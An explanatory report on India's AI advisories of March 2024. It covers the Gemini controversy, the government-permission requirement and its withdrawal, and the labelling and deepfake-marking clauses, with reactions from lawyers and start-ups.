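# India's revised AI advisory of 15 March 2024 and the end of its government-permission requirement

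## Platform law in India and the advisory of 1 March 2024

On 15 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) replaced an advisory on artificial intelligence that it had sent to online companies two weeks earlier. The ministry had first told companies to get government permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI to Indian users. It then dropped that requirement but still asked for warning labels, as the law firm AZB & Partners explained in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). The change matters because the ministry had tried to set up something close to a licensing system for AI by letter, without a new statute or rule.

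### Intermediaries and safe harbour

Both letters concern the duties of "intermediaries". Section 2 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) defines an intermediary as any person who, on behalf of someone else, receives, stores or transmits an electronic record or provides a service with respect to it. The Income Tax Department's copy of the act, *Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000), lists examples including telecom companies, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. A company is an intermediary only "with respect to any particular electronic records", so it can be an intermediary for a video that a customer uploads and also the author of the text on its own home page.

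Parliament amended the Act in 2008 to exempt intermediaries from liability for third-party information, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021*, a review by an independent research group. Lawyers call this exemption, in section 79, the safe harbour. UNODC's *Section 79* (2000), a copy in a United Nations database of legislation, lists its conditions. An intermediary must either only provide access to a system that carries other people's information, or not start the transmission, choose the receiver, or select or modify the content. In both cases it must also observe "due diligence" and follow any guidelines the central government prescribes. It loses the protection if it took part in the unlawful act, or if it does not quickly remove unlawful material after learning of it or hearing of it from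 the government.

The government specified these due diligence requirements in MeitY's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021), or the IT Rules. Under Rule 7, quoted in itlaw.in's *IT Rules 2021* (2021), an intermediary that fails to observe the Rules loses safe harbour and becomes liable to punishment under any law in force, including the Indian Penal Code. The company could then be held liable for what its users had posted, but a prosecutor or claimant would still have to show that the content broke some law.

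Rule 3(1)(b), the provision that matters most for the advisories, obliges an intermediary to tell users its terms and to make "reasonable efforts" to keep eleven kinds of information off its service. In the version of April 2023, the list includes material that belongs to someone else, infringes a patent, trademark or copyright, impersonates another person, or is harmful to a child. One entry covers obscenity, invasion of privacy, gender-based harassment, racially objectionable material, encouragement of money laundering or gambling, and the promotion of religious or caste enmity with intent to incite violence. Another covers misinformation communicated "knowingly and intentionally" and messages that deceive people about their origin. The remaining entries cover threats to India's security, foreign relations or public order; computer viruses; unverified online games; advertisements for games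 that are not permissible; and anything that violates any law in force.

Intermediaries already had to make efforts to stop their users from posting such material. The amendment of April 2023 also required an intermediary to make those efforts "by itself", which has some bearing on AI because, on a natural reading, it extends the duty to what the company itself publishes. PRS Legislative Research found several of the listed grounds subjective and overbroad. The Rules as a whole were also in dispute, and Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, counted 17 petitions against them before Indian courts in early March 2024.

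Section 87 of the IT Act (lawx.in, *Section 87 of The Information Technology Act, 2000*, 2000) allows the central government to make rules by notification in the Official Gazette, including guidelines for intermediaries under section 79. The government must then lay each rule before both Houses of Parliament for thirty days, and the Houses can agree to modify or annul it. PRS Legislative Research's *Parliament to examine rules notified by the government* recounts that P. Rajeeve moved a motion in the upper house in 2012 to annul an earlier set of intermediary rules. Such motions are rare. A ministry issues an advisory without any of these steps, by sending a letter to the companies concerned, and lawyers disagreed about how far such a letter could bind anyone.

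### From deepfakes to Gemini

MeitY had been writing to platforms about AI since the previous autumn. Early in November 2023, a deepfake of the actor Rashmika Mandanna, a video that used AI to fake her likeness, spread widely on social media. The ministry responded with an advisory on 7 November, according to Campaign India's *Government issues advisory to social media platforms after Rashmika Mandanna's deepfake video* (2023). The advisory went to "significant social media intermediaries", which the lawyer Arya Tripathy's *Analysis* (2024) defines as social networks with at least five million registered users in India. It asked them to make reasonable efforts to identify misinformation and deepfakes and to remove such content within 36 hours of a report, according to FinTech BizNews' *Govt’s advisory to social media intermediaries to remove deepfakes* (2023). Sinha puts the limit at 24 hours.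 The discrepancy may come from MeitY's IT Rules, which give platforms 24 hours to act on a person's complaint about impersonation, including "artificially morphed images", and 36 hours to act on a court order or government notice.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned about deepfakes on 17 November, and the ministry then held two meetings with internet companies and other interested parties, according to SCC Online's *Advisory against AI-Deepfakes* (2023). That month, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that the government would draft regulations specifically on deepfakes. JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023) reports that the government had not presented a draft by late December.

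Instead the ministry issued a second advisory, this time to all intermediaries, almost certainly on 26 December. MeitY's letter of the following March, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), gives that date, and The Tribune reported the advisory from New Delhi the same day. *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*, from the law firm JSA, gives 23 December.

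The ministry declined to share the full December text at the time. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state (a junior minister) for IT, summarised it in a written answer to Parliament on 7 February 2024 (MeitY, *Action Against Deepfakes*, 2024). Companies had to tell users what Rule 3(1)(b) prohibits, both at registration and at every login, and warn them of the criminal penalties. They also had to find and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes, and keep out advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps. Most of this restated or elaborated existing rules, and the ministry repeated that a company in breach would lose its safe harbour.

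AZB & Partners, relying on a press report of 4 January 2024, write that MeitY had spoken of amending Rule 3(1)(b) to add due diligence requirements for AI models if a planned Digital India Act took longer than expected. Some intervention on AI was therefore already likely before the quarrel with Google began.

That quarrel started when the journalist Arnab Ray posted screenshots from Gemini, Google's chatbot. Asked "Is Modi a fascist?", Gemini answered that Modi was "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", Mukherji reported in *Google AI’s answer on whether Modi is ‘fascist’ sparks outrage in India*. The same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky produced no similar answer. For Trump, Gemini sent the user to Google's search engine, according to The Tribune's *AI tool's reply on PM has Google in trouble*.

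Chandrasekhar took up the complaint on X on 23 February. Scroll.in's *'IT Act violation', says Union minister on Google AI tool's reply* (2024) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that the answers were "direct violations of Rule 3(1)(b)" and also broke several provisions of the criminal code. He did not say which of the eleven entries he had in mind, and it is hard to find one that fits. The closest is misinformation, but a statement that some experts hold a view is not patently false if some do. Ray had complained that Gemini treated Modi more harshly than foreign leaders, but the list has no entry for political bias.

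The minister's claim has a second difficulty. Safe harbour protects a company that passes on other people's information without selecting or modifying it, but Gemini had composed the answer itself. Tripathy assumes that the developer of a chatbot such as ChatGPT can be an intermediary, and Chandrasekhar evidently assumed the same of Google. But a law about carriers and hosts fits a machine that writes its own text rather badly, and neither the minister's posts nor the later advisory addressed this.

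A Google spokesperson said on 24 February that the company had worked quickly to address the issue, and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and political topics. Chandrasekhar responded the same day in a post quoted in Telangana Today's *‘Digital Nagriks’ not to be experimented with ‘unreliable’ AI models* (2024). He wrote that "‘Sorry Unreliable’ does not exempt from law" and that India's "Digital Nagriks" (digital citizens) were not to be experimented on with "unreliable" platforms, algorithms or models. Newspapers reported that the ministry was preparing a notice demanding an explanation from Google.

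The advisory issued six days later used the word "unreliable". This is the best evidence that the Gemini affair influenced the text, because the advisory does not mention Google or Modi. The Free Press Journal's *AI Advisory Applicable To Big Platforms, Not On Start-Ups* and Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) both place the advisory after the controversy, which makes a link plausible but does not show that Gemini was the only cause. The ministry's stated reason was that intermediaries were failing in their due diligence, and its work on deepfakes had been leading towards some further step for months.

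A general election was also approaching, and the Internet Governance Project drew attention to the timing. The March letter has a clause against threats to "the integrity of the electoral process". Tripathy notes that OpenAI representatives met officials of the Election Commission of India in February to discuss how to prevent misuse of ChatGPT.

### The letter of 1 March

MeitY issued the new advisory on the evening of Friday 1 March, NDTV reported. The two-page letter was addressed to "all intermediaries / platforms" and carried the name of Sandip Chatterjee, the coordinator of the ministry's cyber law group. The December advisory and the IT Rules were attached.

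The 1 March advisory required "explicit permission of the Government of India" for the use of "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, generative AI, software or algorithms, and for their availability to users on the "Indian Internet". Under the same sentence, companies also had to label the "possible and inherent fallibility or unreliability" of the output before deployment, in addition to getting permission. Other clauses covered unlawful content, bias, notices to users and the marking of possible deepfakes, and most of them remained in the 15 March text.

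Read literally, the requirement was broad, covering "software(s) or algorithm(s)" as well as large language models. It set no minimum company size, so it applied to a two-person start-up as well as to Google, until Chandrasekhar said otherwise on X three days later. The ministry did not exempt products already on the market, and because it asked for compliance "with immediate effect", a company already running a chatbot in India had no grace period in which to apply.

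It is difficult to say how much of this the ministry meant, because it defined none of the requirement's key terms. "Under-testing" could describe a model that is still being tested or one that has been tested too little. NDTV took it in the first sense; Sinha wrote "undertested", and AZB & Partners used both "under-tested" and "untested". The first sense would include a trial version that had been tested extensively but exclude a finished product that had been tested too little.

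The term "unreliable" was even less clear. Tripathy observed that even the most widely used AI tools keep changing and have margins of error, and that India had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratory for establishing that a model was reliable. Under the letter's labelling clause, fallibility is "inherent" in the output, so every such model is unreliable to some degree and the term excludes none of them.

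Neither the IT Act nor the IT Rules defines "platform", as Tripathy, Sinha and AZB & Partners pointed out. Some platforms are not intermediaries, such as Tripathy's example of an online shop that sells its own stock. She thought that regulating such companies through the advisory would be open to challenge. The Act does not define "Indian Internet" either, and the definition of "Internet" that the Rules attach to online games describes a worldwide network. A foreign developer whose model anyone in India could reach through a browser had no way to tell whether it was offering a service on the "Indian Internet".

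Even a company that was sure the requirement applied to it could not have worked out how to comply. MeitY named no office to receive applications, published no form and set no time limit for a decision. It did not specify a test for models to pass or say what evidence it would need to approve one. The only contact details in the letter were Chatterjee's. Tripathy contrasted this with the United States executive order on AI of October 2023, which required developers to disclose safety tests and other critical findings to the government but not to obtain a licence. In her view, if MeitY wanted a system of prior permission, it would have to specify the parameters, the standards and the approval process.

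The letter nevertheless had a threatening tone. The ministry warned of "potential penal consequences" for intermediaries, platforms and even their users "when identified", including prosecution under the IT Act and other criminal statutes. The warning applies only to breaches of the IT Act and the IT Rules, neither of which requires anyone to seek permission for an AI model. A company's lawyers might have taken some comfort from that, but a founder reading the letter would hardly have noticed it.

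Finally, the ministry asked every intermediary to submit an "Action Taken-cum-Status Report", an account of what it had done to comply, within 15 days. It did not specify a format. Lexplosion, a compliance firm, calculated the deadline as 16 March in *Centre re-iterates requirement for compliance with due-diligence obligations* (2024). The ministry replaced the advisory the evening before that deadline.

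## What the 15 March text removed, kept and changed

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent out the revised advisory on the evening of Friday 15 March. It issued the letter "in suppression of" the 1 March advisory, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Removes Permit Requirement For Untested AI Models; Calls For Labelling Content*. The ministry presumably meant "supersession". The December advisory on misinformation remained in place, JSA noted. The ministry did not publish either letter online at the time, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *India Drops Plan To Require Approval For AI Model Launches*. Journalists and lawyers obtained copies of the new one, and the right-hand column below is based on their quotations and summaries. The middle column follows the ministry's 1 March letter.

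| Subject | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Companies need explicit government permission to offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI | No permission needed |
| Warning label | Companies must label the output's possible fallibility or unreliability before deployment | Same duty, now also covering "further development" of such models |
| Notice to users | Companies may use a "consent popup" | Companies may use a consent pop-up or an equivalent mechanism |
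| Unlawful content | AI must not let users share content that Rule 3(1)(b) prohibits, or break the IT Act | Same, plus other laws in force |
| Bias and elections | Services must not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten the electoral process | Same |
| Terms of service | Companies must tell users the consequences of dealing with unlawful information | Same |
| Form of the deepfake marker | A label, or permanent unique metadata or another identifier | Same |
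| What the marker reveals | Origin in the intermediary's tools, or the user, the intermediary and the "creator or first originator" | Origin in the intermediary's tools and, if a user makes changes, that user or the computer resource involved |
| Penalties | Possible prosecution for breaches of the IT Act or IT Rules | Substantially the same |
| Compliance | Immediate, with a status report within 15 days | Immediate, with no report |
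| Addressees | All intermediaries and platforms | Same |

### Permission, reports and penalties

The ministry removed the permission requirement by rewriting one sentence. Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout* quotes the new version from a copy reviewed by the news site Moneycontrol. "Under-testing" became "under-tested", which suggests models that have had too little testing. "Indian Internet" became "users in India", which is easier for a foreign developer to understand, and the weaker "should" replaced "must".

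One change widened the advisory to cover "foundational" models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products, and "further development on such models". A small firm that adapts someone else's model to give farmers advice in Marathi would therefore have to consider the warning label, even if it had never trained a large model itself.

The 15 March text also dropped the status report, although companies still had to comply immediately, as Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) reported. In December the ministry had asked for a similar report within a week. Hindustan Times' *Under-testing AI models must get govt permission before deployment* reported that in early March it was still unclear whether the companies had submitted one. After 15 March MeitY had no routine way to find out which companies had complied, and it would no longer learn of launches in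 advance.

The 15 March text removed the permission requirement, the heaviest obligation in the first letter. Business Today and MyInd's *Indian government withdraws advisory mandating approval for new AI products* (2024) both said that the obligations remained the same and that the ministry had only toned down the language, which is a fair description of several clauses but not of the whole advisory.

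The revised advisory kept the threat to prosecute intermediaries, platforms and users that was already in the 1 March letter, but did not enlarge it. *India's foray into regulating AI*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the second advisory did "expand the consequences for noncompliance" because all three could now face prosecution under the IT Act and other criminal laws. Yet IAPP's own summary of the 1 March letter mentions "potential penal consequences". JSA also lists the threat among the changes in the revision. Saraf and Partners' *Advisory on AI usage by platforms and intermediaries* leaves it out of a list of key changes and summarises the revised clause in almost the same terms as the old one.

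### Warning labels and notices to users

No official decided which models were unreliable, so each company had to judge its own. The legal website IPRMENTLAW took the labelling clause to cover every AI product, since no model is fully reliable, and expected compliance costs to rise.

Tripathy was less worried. She read the clause as a condition for deploying a product, not a requirement to mark each answer, and thought a minimal disclaimer should suffice. If she is right, the vagueness of "unreliable" matters much less than it did under the 1 March text, when a company that wrongly judged its model reliable risked launching without permission. Under the revised text, the company risked only omitting a disclaimer, and it could avoid that by labelling everything.

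MeitY did not settle how prominent the warning has to be. ChatGPT already carried a standing disclaimer beneath the box where users type, and IPRMENTLAW asked whether this was an "equivalent mechanism" or whether OpenAI would have to add something more like a pop-up. The pop-up is optional in both letters, because the March 1 text has "may be used" and The Tribune's reporter Banerjee quotes the same verb from the revision. That favours the standing disclaimer, but the mechanism is meant to inform users "explicitly", and people soon stop noticing small print that never changes.

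JSA instead objected that a consent pop-up normally asks users to agree to something, whereas the ministry only wanted them to know that the output might be wrong. It is unclear what a user would have agreed to by clicking "I agree". The March 1 letter attached no legal effect to the click, and none of the accounts of the revision mentions one.

The clause on terms of service caused the least trouble. Companies had to tell users that dealing in unlawful information could lead to removal of the material, suspension or closure of their accounts, and legal punishment. AZB & Partners and IPRMENTLAW traced this to Rule 3(1)(c) of the IT Rules, which already required intermediaries to give such warnings. The Rules require a reminder only once a year. Hindustan Times had reported in January that MeitY was considering reminders about prohibited content every 15 days, but MeitY's March 1 letter included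 no such interval.

### Unlawful content, bias and elections

Rule 3(1)(b) requires an intermediary to make "reasonable efforts" against prohibited content. In both letters, MeitY asked companies to "ensure" that their AI did not permit users to share it, which is a stricter standard. A platform whose good detection system missed a fake video might have complied with the Rule but not with a literal reading of the advisory.

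The revised clause also extends to "other laws in force". AZB & Partners called the result "expansive to say the least", and JSA and Saraf and Partners also saw it as a widening. The addition changes little for content, because the last entry in Rule 3(1)(b) already covers information that violates any law in force. It could matter more for conduct. Someone who uses a chatbot to falsify a company's accounts may break a law outside the IT Act without publishing anything, and the revised wording seems to make the platform responsible for preventing that too.

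IPRMENTLAW raised the more basic problem that chatbot users also supply text. If typing an unlawful prompt counts as uploading unlawful content, the platform could be in breach before the model answers. No platform can fully control what people type or stop them from posting screenshots of private conversations elsewhere. AZB & Partners were unsure about services that offer no AI tools of their own but whose users post material made with other providers' tools.

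The ministry kept the clause on bias, discrimination and "the integrity of the electoral process" without defining any of these terms. AZB & Partners pointed out that neither the IT Act nor Rule 3(1)(b) specifically lists content whose bias might influence an election, so each company would have to apply its own standard. IPRMENTLAW asked whether a true statement about a political leader could threaten the electoral process. Tripathy thought the electoral part was manageable because it targeted misinformation the Rules already prohibited, but she considered the duty to prevent bias onerous. Bias can enter at any stage from design to deployment, and some of it shows only when people use a system in a particular setting. She gave the example of a model trained on Indian languages with gendered nouns, which may give a gendered answer where the user expected a neutral one, and a test designed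 for English may not detect this.

An experiment by Hindustan Times shows how hard the clause would be to apply to politics. The newspaper asked Krutrim, a chatbot from the Indian company Ola, whether Modi was a fascist, the question that had got Gemini into trouble. Krutrim replied that its knowledge of the topic was limited. It answered similar questions about Xi Jinping and Adolf Hitler in detail, and also discussed whether the former prime minister Indira Gandhi had been a fascist. If treating leaders differently is bias, Krutrim was biased in Modi's favour. Gemini by then referred users to Google's search engine for both Modi and Gandhi, which was more even but left the question unanswered. The advisory gives no way to decide which chatbot complied.

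### Marking possible deepfakes

The deepfake clause applies when an intermediary's software or other computer resource "permits or facilitates" the synthetic creation, generation or modification of text, audio, images or video that someone could use as misinformation or a deepfake. It applies even if nobody deceived anyone or meant to. The clause does not mention AI, so an ordinary photo editor could fall under it. Banerjee reported that the government had asked big companies not to permit such material at all, but the passage that Outlook Business quotes contains instructions for marking the material when companies do permit it.

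Neither letter defines "deepfake". According to Hindustan Times, MeitY had been considering in January whether to define it as audio or visual content that was created or altered electronically and that people could perceive as true. In November 2024 the ministry told Parliament, in *Initiatives to Counter Deepfake Technology* (2024), that deepfakes were "another form of misinformation powered by Artificial Intelligence". On that view, the word adds nothing to "misinformation", which appears beside it in the clause. Tripathy found "synthetic" just as unclear, since everything an AI model produces depends on data that people have fed into it. She thought the most plausible reading would cover much of what these tools generate from users' prompts, well beyond the fakes the ministry had in mind.

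Once the clause applies, the company can either label the material, for instance with a visible caption, or embed permanent and unique metadata or some other identifier. Metadata is information stored in a file about the file itself, such as the program that made it. Only people and websites with the means to read metadata can use it, so a company could follow this part of the letter without giving the ordinary viewer any sign that an image was fake.

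The main change is to what the marker must reveal. Under the revised text, it must show that the material came from the intermediary's computer resource. According to the sentence MyInd quotes, if a user then changes the material, the metadata should make it possible to identify "such user or computer resource". MyInd reports that the letter no longer mentions the "first originator", as does TechCrunch, which reviewed a copy.

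Several lawyers reported otherwise. JSA wrote that the marker now had to identify the originator and anyone who modified the material. Khan (2024), in *MeitY revises advisory on AI and removes requirement of consent*, quotes the revised advisory as including the "creator or first originator", and Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* lists the same duty. But Khan's quotation matches the March 1 letter word for word, and Lexplosion still uses "under-testing" and "Indian Internet", terms the ministry had replaced in the sentence Inc42 quotes. Khan and Lexplosion probably worked from the old text, and the press accounts are more credible on this point.

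The removal of the phrase about the originator may matter less than it seems. TechCrunch described the old duty as identifying the originator of "any particular message", which recalls the long argument in India over tracing messages on WhatsApp. But Hindustan Times had explained on 1 March that the ministry meant the person who made the artificial content, not the person who first sent a widely forwarded message. The sentence in the 1 March advisory also contained an "or". Read literally, it allowed a marker to show either that the material came from the intermediary's tools or who was behind it, so a company could arguably have ignored the originator from the start.

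The new sentence refers only to metadata, so a company that had chosen a visible label could not tell whether it now needed metadata as well. Saraf and Partners took "changes" to mean changes to the metadata, while IPRMENTLAW took it to mean changes to the material, which better fits a clause about deepfakes. Because the wording is "user or computer resource", a company could also argue that it had to identify only the editing program, not the person using it.

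IPRMENTLAW welcomed the idea of tracing people who use deepfakes for fraud or to target celebrities. Tripathy expected tagging to be slow and expensive, and asked whether the metadata would count as personal data. AZB & Partners doubted that the technology was ready. People can easily remove a watermark (a signal hidden in the content) at the point of origin, which makes it hard for a site that later hosts the file to establish where it came from. The tools for audio and video were even less ready. MeitY had not specified an acceptable form of label or watermark, and AZB & Partners expected it to work out good practice with the industry later.

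### A hypothetical launch under each text

Suppose a social network with 40 million users in India wants to launch a chatbot with a built-in image editor. The company calls the product a trial version because its engineers have not finished testing it.

Under the March 1 text, the company needs the government's permission to launch the chatbot because the product is plainly "under-testing". It has no office to apply to and no date by which to expect an answer. While it waits, it can write the warning label, amend its terms of service and check the chatbot for bias by any method it likes. It must also build a marker for edited images. A cautious lawyer would ignore the "or" in the text and advise recording the identity of each user who makes an edited image. The company has to report to the ministry on all this within 15 days of the letter, although the product is not yet on the market.

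Under the revised text, the company can launch as soon as its own preparations are complete, and it sends no report to the ministry. It puts a disclaimer under the text box and perhaps shows a notice the first time a user opens the chatbot. It does the same work on terms of service and bias as before, and the ministry still provides no test for bias.

The image editor remains the difficult case. A user might upload a photograph of a politician and ask the editor to put her in a prison cell. The picture could mislead people, so the company adds metadata showing that its tool produced it. If a second user crops the picture in the same editor, the company can add that user's account number to the file. If the second user opens it in another company's program, the first company cannot control what that program records. If the second user takes a screenshot, the new file will normally lack the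 original metadata. A visible caption would survive the screenshot, but cropping would remove it if it sat at the edge of the image.

The clause also covers text, such as a false quotation the chatbot might attribute to the same politician. Text is harder still, because copying the words into a message leaves any metadata behind.

### Who received the letter

MeitY sent the revised advisory to eight services: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google/YouTube (for Gemini), Twitter, Snapchat, Microsoft/LinkedIn (for OpenAI) and the Indian social network ShareChat. According to Business Today, the same eight had received the December advisory and the March 1 letter. Inc42 reported that Adobe and two Indian AI developers, Sarvam AI and Krutrim, did not receive the revision.

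This was an odd selection for a letter about AI models. The press described the eight as significant social media intermediaries, but a chatbot may not belong in that category. Achiverai's *AI advisory is only for significant platforms, says MoS IT Rajeev Chandrasekhar*, a repost of a Hindustan Times article, points out that social media intermediaries connect users with one another, whereas ChatGPT, Gemini and Krutrim connect a user with a machine. The ministry reached two of these products because their companies also run social networks or video sites, but it missed the third. Adobe's absence is stranger, since it sells some of the best-known software for altering images.

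The letter's wording covered all intermediaries and platforms, far more than the firms that received it. Khan concluded that it applied to every intermediary using AI, and Tripathy advised all intermediaries to heed it until MeitY formally clarified the matter. She also expected it to affect developers that were not intermediaries themselves, because an intermediary using another firm's model would want contractual protection. That might include warranties, audits and a promise to cover its losses. Sarvam AI could therefore find the advisory's terms in a customer's contract even if it never received the letter.

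The revised advisory had the same addressees as the March 1 letter, though JSA also listed scope among the changes. JSA wrote that the revision extended due diligence to all intermediaries and platforms, while the old advisory and the clarification that followed had covered only "significant/large" ones. The March 1 letter does not contain the words "significant" or "large". The limit came from ministers' statements a few days later, which exempted start-ups.

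JSA may have noticed that the ministry could have written the exemption into the new text but did not. AZB & Partners stated directly that the revised advisory included none of the clarifications. When the ministry described its AI advisories to Parliament in November 2024, it said it had issued them to "intermediaries/platforms" and again mentioned no exception for small companies.

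## Why the government retreated and how the revision was received

Press reports and law firms' notes on the revised advisory quote no official reason for dropping the permission requirement. The best evidence of the government's motive is what ministers and their critics said in the first two weeks of March 2024, and which parts of the original letter the ministry deleted.

### Founders and investors object

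Founders and investors attacked the March 1 advisory the weekend after the ministry sent it. TechCrunch's *India reverses AI stance, requires government approval for model launches* collected several of their posts. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India". Martin Casado, a partner at the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called it a "travesty". Pratik Desai, whose start-up Kissan AI was training a low-cost model to recognise crop pests and diseases, wrote that the news was "terrible and demotivating" after four years of full-time work on AI for Indian farmers.

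Bindu Reddy, chief executive of Abacus AI, predicted forms in triplicate and "a dozen hoops to jump through" in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI advisory not applicable to startups*, and added that "this is how monopolies thrive". Start-ups quoted by Sinha said that only giant corporations could afford the testing and the approval process. An application would take a much larger share of a two-person company's budget than of Google's. The rule, which followed a quarrel with Google, could therefore have protected Google from smaller rivals.

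Other critics compared the advisory to earlier Indian policies. Deccan Herald (2024) reported that one user of X called it India's "AI Salt Tax", after the colonial tax that Gandhi marched against in 1930. The Internet Governance Project recorded warnings of a new "license-raj", the system of permits that controlled much of Indian industry until the reforms of 1991. The columnist Mihir Sharma gave more recent examples in *India's AI regulators need scalpels, not hammers*. Until 2021, Sharma wrote, India banned drones or regulated them so heavily that foreign competitors gained a lead it probably could not close, and in 2008 the central bank limited mobile payments to registered banks. Sharma accepted that the government was right to worry about fakes in an election with 900 million possible voters, but thought it had again chosen the wrong tool.

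### The ministers' clarifications

As early as Saturday 2 March, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, had described a milder policy based on users' consent rather than the government's. According to the news site ThePrint, he advised platforms to tell consumers openly about any product still under trial and to "seek consent from them" before deploying it. He did not withdraw the permission requirement that day, but two weeks later the clause retained only disclosure and a notice to users.

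On 4 March he posted on X that only large platforms would have to seek permission and that the requirement "will not apply to startups". In the same post, quoted in ThePrint's *Govt clarifies on advisory asking companies to seek nod for AI platforms*, he defended permission, labelling and disclosure together as an "insurance policy to platforms who can otherwise be sued by consumers".

A second post the same day came closer to treating the advisory as mere advice. Sinha summarises it as a reminder that platforms already faced criminal liability and the loss of safe harbour if an undertested product enabled unlawful content, and that they could protect themselves by asking for permission first. The minister sounded annoyed, blaming "noise and confusion" on people who should have known better and adding a shrugging emoji. He had been blunter in earlier remarks that TechCrunch cites, calling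 the letter a signal of "the future of regulation" and telling companies that, for the time being, the ministry was using an advisory to ask them to comply.

The insurance argument is reasonable for labels and consent, because a user who has read a warning has a weaker complaint when an answer is wrong. The benefit of permission is less clear, because Section 79 of the IT Act does not list government approval among the conditions of safe harbour. Sinha asked which legal provision allowed the government to shield a platform that had broken the law and why, if permission really was insurance, the minister was denying it to start-ups.

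Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, defined the advisory's scope differently, saying at a press conference on 4 March that it applied to social media platforms and not to platforms working in healthcare or agriculture, The Wire reported. He insisted that it was advice to "test your model before launching", not a "regulatory framework". Inc42's *Amid Outcry From Startups, Centre Exempts Healthcare, Agri Platforms* reports that he said testing mattered for "the safety of citizens and democracy" and complained that "some people came and said sorry we didn't test the model enough". He did not name Google, but the remark fits its apology over Gemini.

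Within a few hours, the two ministers had set different limits on who needed permission. Chandrasekhar's depended on the company's size and Vaishnaw's on the type of service. A large company offering an AI tool to hospitals needed permission according to Chandrasekhar but not Vaishnaw, and so did a large chatbot company with no social network. Desai was exempt under both because he ran an agriculture start-up. He called the exemption "a good start" and asked for revenue and user thresholds that would define a start-up, Deccan Herald reported. The ministry never added such thresholds to the advisory.

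Exempting small companies also had a drawback. The Internet Governance Project pointed to Krutrim, an Indian chatbot that gave users inaccurate and invented answers after its launch in February but provoked far less reaction than Gemini. Because the harm from a false answer has little to do with the size of the company that built the model, the project argued that a rule based on size alone would fail to prevent harm and might damage competition.

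The mailing list is some evidence that the ministers did not invent the exemption under pressure. The eight services on it were all significant social media intermediaries, and datenschutz notizen's *A tale of two advisories* infers that these were the "significant platforms" Chandrasekhar meant. A Hindustan Times article reposted by Achiverai also names Adobe as a recipient, which fits the ministers' account less well. Even so, the ministry seems to have been thinking mainly of big platforms when it wrote a letter that covered everyone.

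### The developers' list and the replacement

The clarifications did not satisfy developers. The Fifth Elephant, a community of data and AI practitioners, compiled a list of nine concerns from developers, founders, lawyers and policy analysts, meant for the ministry. Hasgeek's *AI ecosystem feedback on MeitY’s Advisory* is undated, but it discusses the minister's posts and includes a request for more time to comply, so it dates from between 4 March and mid-March.

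Several concerns were about the letter's undefined terms, its lack of a testing standard, and the absence of an office and procedure for applications. The community also asked whether a company that had never received the letter still had to file a status report, and whether a minister's posts had legal force when the ministry had not officially announced their contents. It also repeated the fear that small firms would suffer and large ones would gain a monopoly.

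According to Hasgeek, the developers asked the ministry to extend the deadline, hold continuing public consultations, and officially clarify the advisory while reconsidering the compliance clause until it had enforceable rules.

The 15 March replacement only partly met these demands. It resolved the questions about permission and the status report but not those about definitions and testing, and it gave companies no extra time to meet the remaining duties. No account of those two weeks mentions a public consultation.

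Days after the first advisory, Google said it was restricting the election-related questions Gemini would answer in India, according to The Indian Express' *Centre scraps requirement to seek its nod before launching ‘untested’ AI*. The newspaper treats the restriction as an effect of the advisory. The Google statement it quotes cites an "abundance of caution" and does not mention the ministry, so the connection is likely but unproven.

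### Competing explanations

The new letter did not explain the change. The ministry's stated reason, as quoted by Outlook Business, was that companies were often negligent in their due diligence, which would justify issuing an advisory but not softening one. AI Spectrum India's *India's MeitY advisory on AI sparks industry debate* states that the ministry withdrew the permission requirement "without explanation". Journalists and lawyers have had to infer the motive, and only some say so. AZB & Partners, for example, wrote that the ministry acted "presumably due to industry concerns".

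Most accounts attribute the revision to backlash. The Indian Express wrote that the ministry amended the advisory after "intense backlash", and the TechCrunch report excerpted by Slashdot cites criticism from Indian and foreign entrepreneurs and investors. The timing supports this explanation. Two ministers narrowed the advisory on the first working day after it went out, and the ministry dropped the permission requirement within two weeks. The government also had a reason to care about investors' opinions, because in the same month it launched the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme to which it committed about $1.3 billion (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024, *India's Advance on AI Regulation*).

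The loudest critics spoke for start-ups, which the ministers had already promised on 4 March to exempt. If start-ups had been the only concern, the ministry could have written that exemption into the new advisory and kept the permission requirement for Google, Meta and Microsoft. Instead, it dropped the requirement for the large companies too, and the wording of the remaining provisions still covered start-ups. Perhaps the large companies lobbied in private, but there is no public evidence of it.

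The trade association nasscom would have been the obvious channel for such lobbying. Its president, Debjani Ghosh, had warned in February that too much emphasis on regulation could hold back AI in India, as CIOTechOutlook's *Overemphasis on Regulation Could Impede India's AI Growth* (2024) reported. On 27 February the association held a closed-door workshop on synthetic media with officials from MeitY and other departments, according to nasscom's *Public Policy Monthly Mailer* (2024) for March. The April issue lists submissions to the government on competition law and electronic records, but none on the AI advisory. It also says that new export and patent rules reflected nasscom's suggestions, but makes no such claim about the revision. Nasscom would probably have mentioned the revision as a success if it had led the campaign, although it might have kept quiet about informal conversations.

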